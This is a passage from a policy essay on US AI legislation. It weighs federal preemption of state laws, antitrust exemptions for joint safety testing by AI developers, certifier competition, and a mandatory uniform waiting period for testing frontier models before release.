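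Ball wants several certifiers to compete because he thinks they would adapt faster than a government agency. Competition could also lower standards, as it may when companies choose their own evaluators. His proposal sensibly lets the government revoke certifiers' licences, since a developer would avoid a certifier that might soon lose its licence. But a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry. One variation Ball considers would reduce the danger by ending or weakening the protection above a certain amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would still have a strong reason to prevent the largest disasters.

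### Overriding state laws

Congress is discussing preemption as the reward, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Stan, Klobuchar has insisted in the Senate talks that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Developers would then accept federal testing in exchange for relief from state rules.

That relief could be broad. For three years, the House draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use of models. Besides the state safety laws, it would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. LawAI, a legal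 research institute, also opposed passing the draft as written, but would support a version that overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

Nobody knows how much preemption is worth to developers. Current state laws mainly require disclosure and audits, so complying with them probably costs a leading developer far less than a delay of a few weeks would. The larger benefit of preemption is protection from laws states have not yet passed.

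Preemption is a poor incentive to test, because every developer gets it when the law takes effect, and a developer that tests thoroughly gets no more than one that does the minimum. Companies could also keep the benefit while the tests deteriorated, for instance if Congress cut the evaluators' budget. To prevent this, Congress could delay preemption until the federal tests were running and end it if they stopped. The three-year limit in the House draft would help, because developers would have to ask for preemption again when it expired.

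Federal penalties would have to be large enough to replace what the states had given up. The House draft would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. If Congress enforced a testing period with the same fine, a developer losing $10 million a day by waiting would find it cheaper to release its model early and pay the fine.

### Permission to test together

Developers could save money by testing one another's models and sharing what they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. A competitor may notice a problem that the developer's own staff missed, and it has more reason to look hard than an evaluator the developer pays. But it may also exaggerate a fault to delay a rival.

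American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies that break it can owe three times the damage they caused. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most joint testing is probably lawful. Courts would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition (the "rule of reason"). But he argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies, and that the government added to that uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing its guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

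Felstead suggests several remedies. A 1993 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm. The law probably covers joint work on test methods, though companies would need a contract to get its main protection. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The House draft would extend that law through fiscal 2035, which would help with hacking risks but not with a model that deceives its users or assists with biological weapons.

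Without new legislation, developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Felstead suspects they have not asked because the department might decline to answer and leave them more exposed. Even a favourable reply would not bind the department in future or stop a private lawsuit.

An antitrust exemption for joint safety testing would do the public little harm as long as the companies discuss only safety. They could misuse the meetings to exchange prices or release dates, so the exemption should exclude both. It would reduce the sales lost during testing only if joint work shortened the tests. If all the developers relied on one shared test, any danger it missed could go undetected at every company, so each should keep some evaluators of its own.

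### One waiting period without compensation

Congress could also offer no compensation and make every leading developer wait the same number of days. Each would submit its finished model and receive an answer by a fixed date. The waiting period would start when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and would restart if the developer substantially changed the model.

The argument for this is that a delay costs a developer less when its rivals are delayed too. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait shared by every rival cost a developer only 2.4 percent of its model's first-year earnings, which hardly justifies giving anyone a monopoly. Developers could also run extra tests during the wait without delaying the release further. Congress wouldn't have to define what counts as a copy of a model or estimate anyone's lost profit.

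A law can also impose a pause that developers could not arrange themselves without legal risk. Felstead warns that courts might treat an agreement between developers to pause as an illegal limit on output, however good its purpose. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust rules, so developers that would like to slow down together, but fear their rivals and the courts, would no longer need to negotiate one.

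Tsoy's model gives this option some theoretical support. When a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, developers and the businesses that use their models invest more in safety without being paid to. Very strict rules reduce their profits and may drive a developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, so it is only a rough guide to tests for catastrophic risks.

Foreign competition is the most serious objection. A 90-day wait could use up as much as half of the American lead over Chinese models, while a 30-day wait would use at most about 17 percent of it. This is a good reason to keep the wait short and fund faster tests. Exclusivity within the United States would not solve the problem, because it would not affect customers in other countries. Congress could also let the regulator shorten the wait for everyone once a foreign model with the same dangerous abilities was freely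 available, since holding back American models would then prevent less harm.

A delay for testing would also hurt small firms more than large ones. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nine months of cash left would use up a third of it during a 90-day wait, while a large company could keep selling its older models. Exempting firms by revenue would protect the start-up but would let it release a dangerous model untested. A threshold based on a model's size or computing power would instead require too much testing. Ball points out that the frontier moves so quickly that such thresholds soon cover ordinary models from small firms.

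A better rule would require the wait only for models that clearly exceed already tested models in some dangerous ability. Most small firms would then be exempt because they don't sell such models, and a public loan could support the few others during the wait. Evaluators would need a quick preliminary test to decide which models had to wait, and a developer might try to make its model look weaker than it was.

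Ball also notes that developers now change their models almost every week. A 90-day wait for each change would be unworkable and would delay repairs to safety faults. Minor updates would need a check that takes hours or days, and the full wait would apply only to substantial gains in ability.

Mandatory testing would also hurt users by delaying every new model, including models that could help doctors or find security flaws before criminals did. Compensating developers would not make up for that delay. Congress would have to judge whether the dangers evaluators could find in those weeks justified the delay, and shorten it if evaluators kept finding nothing.
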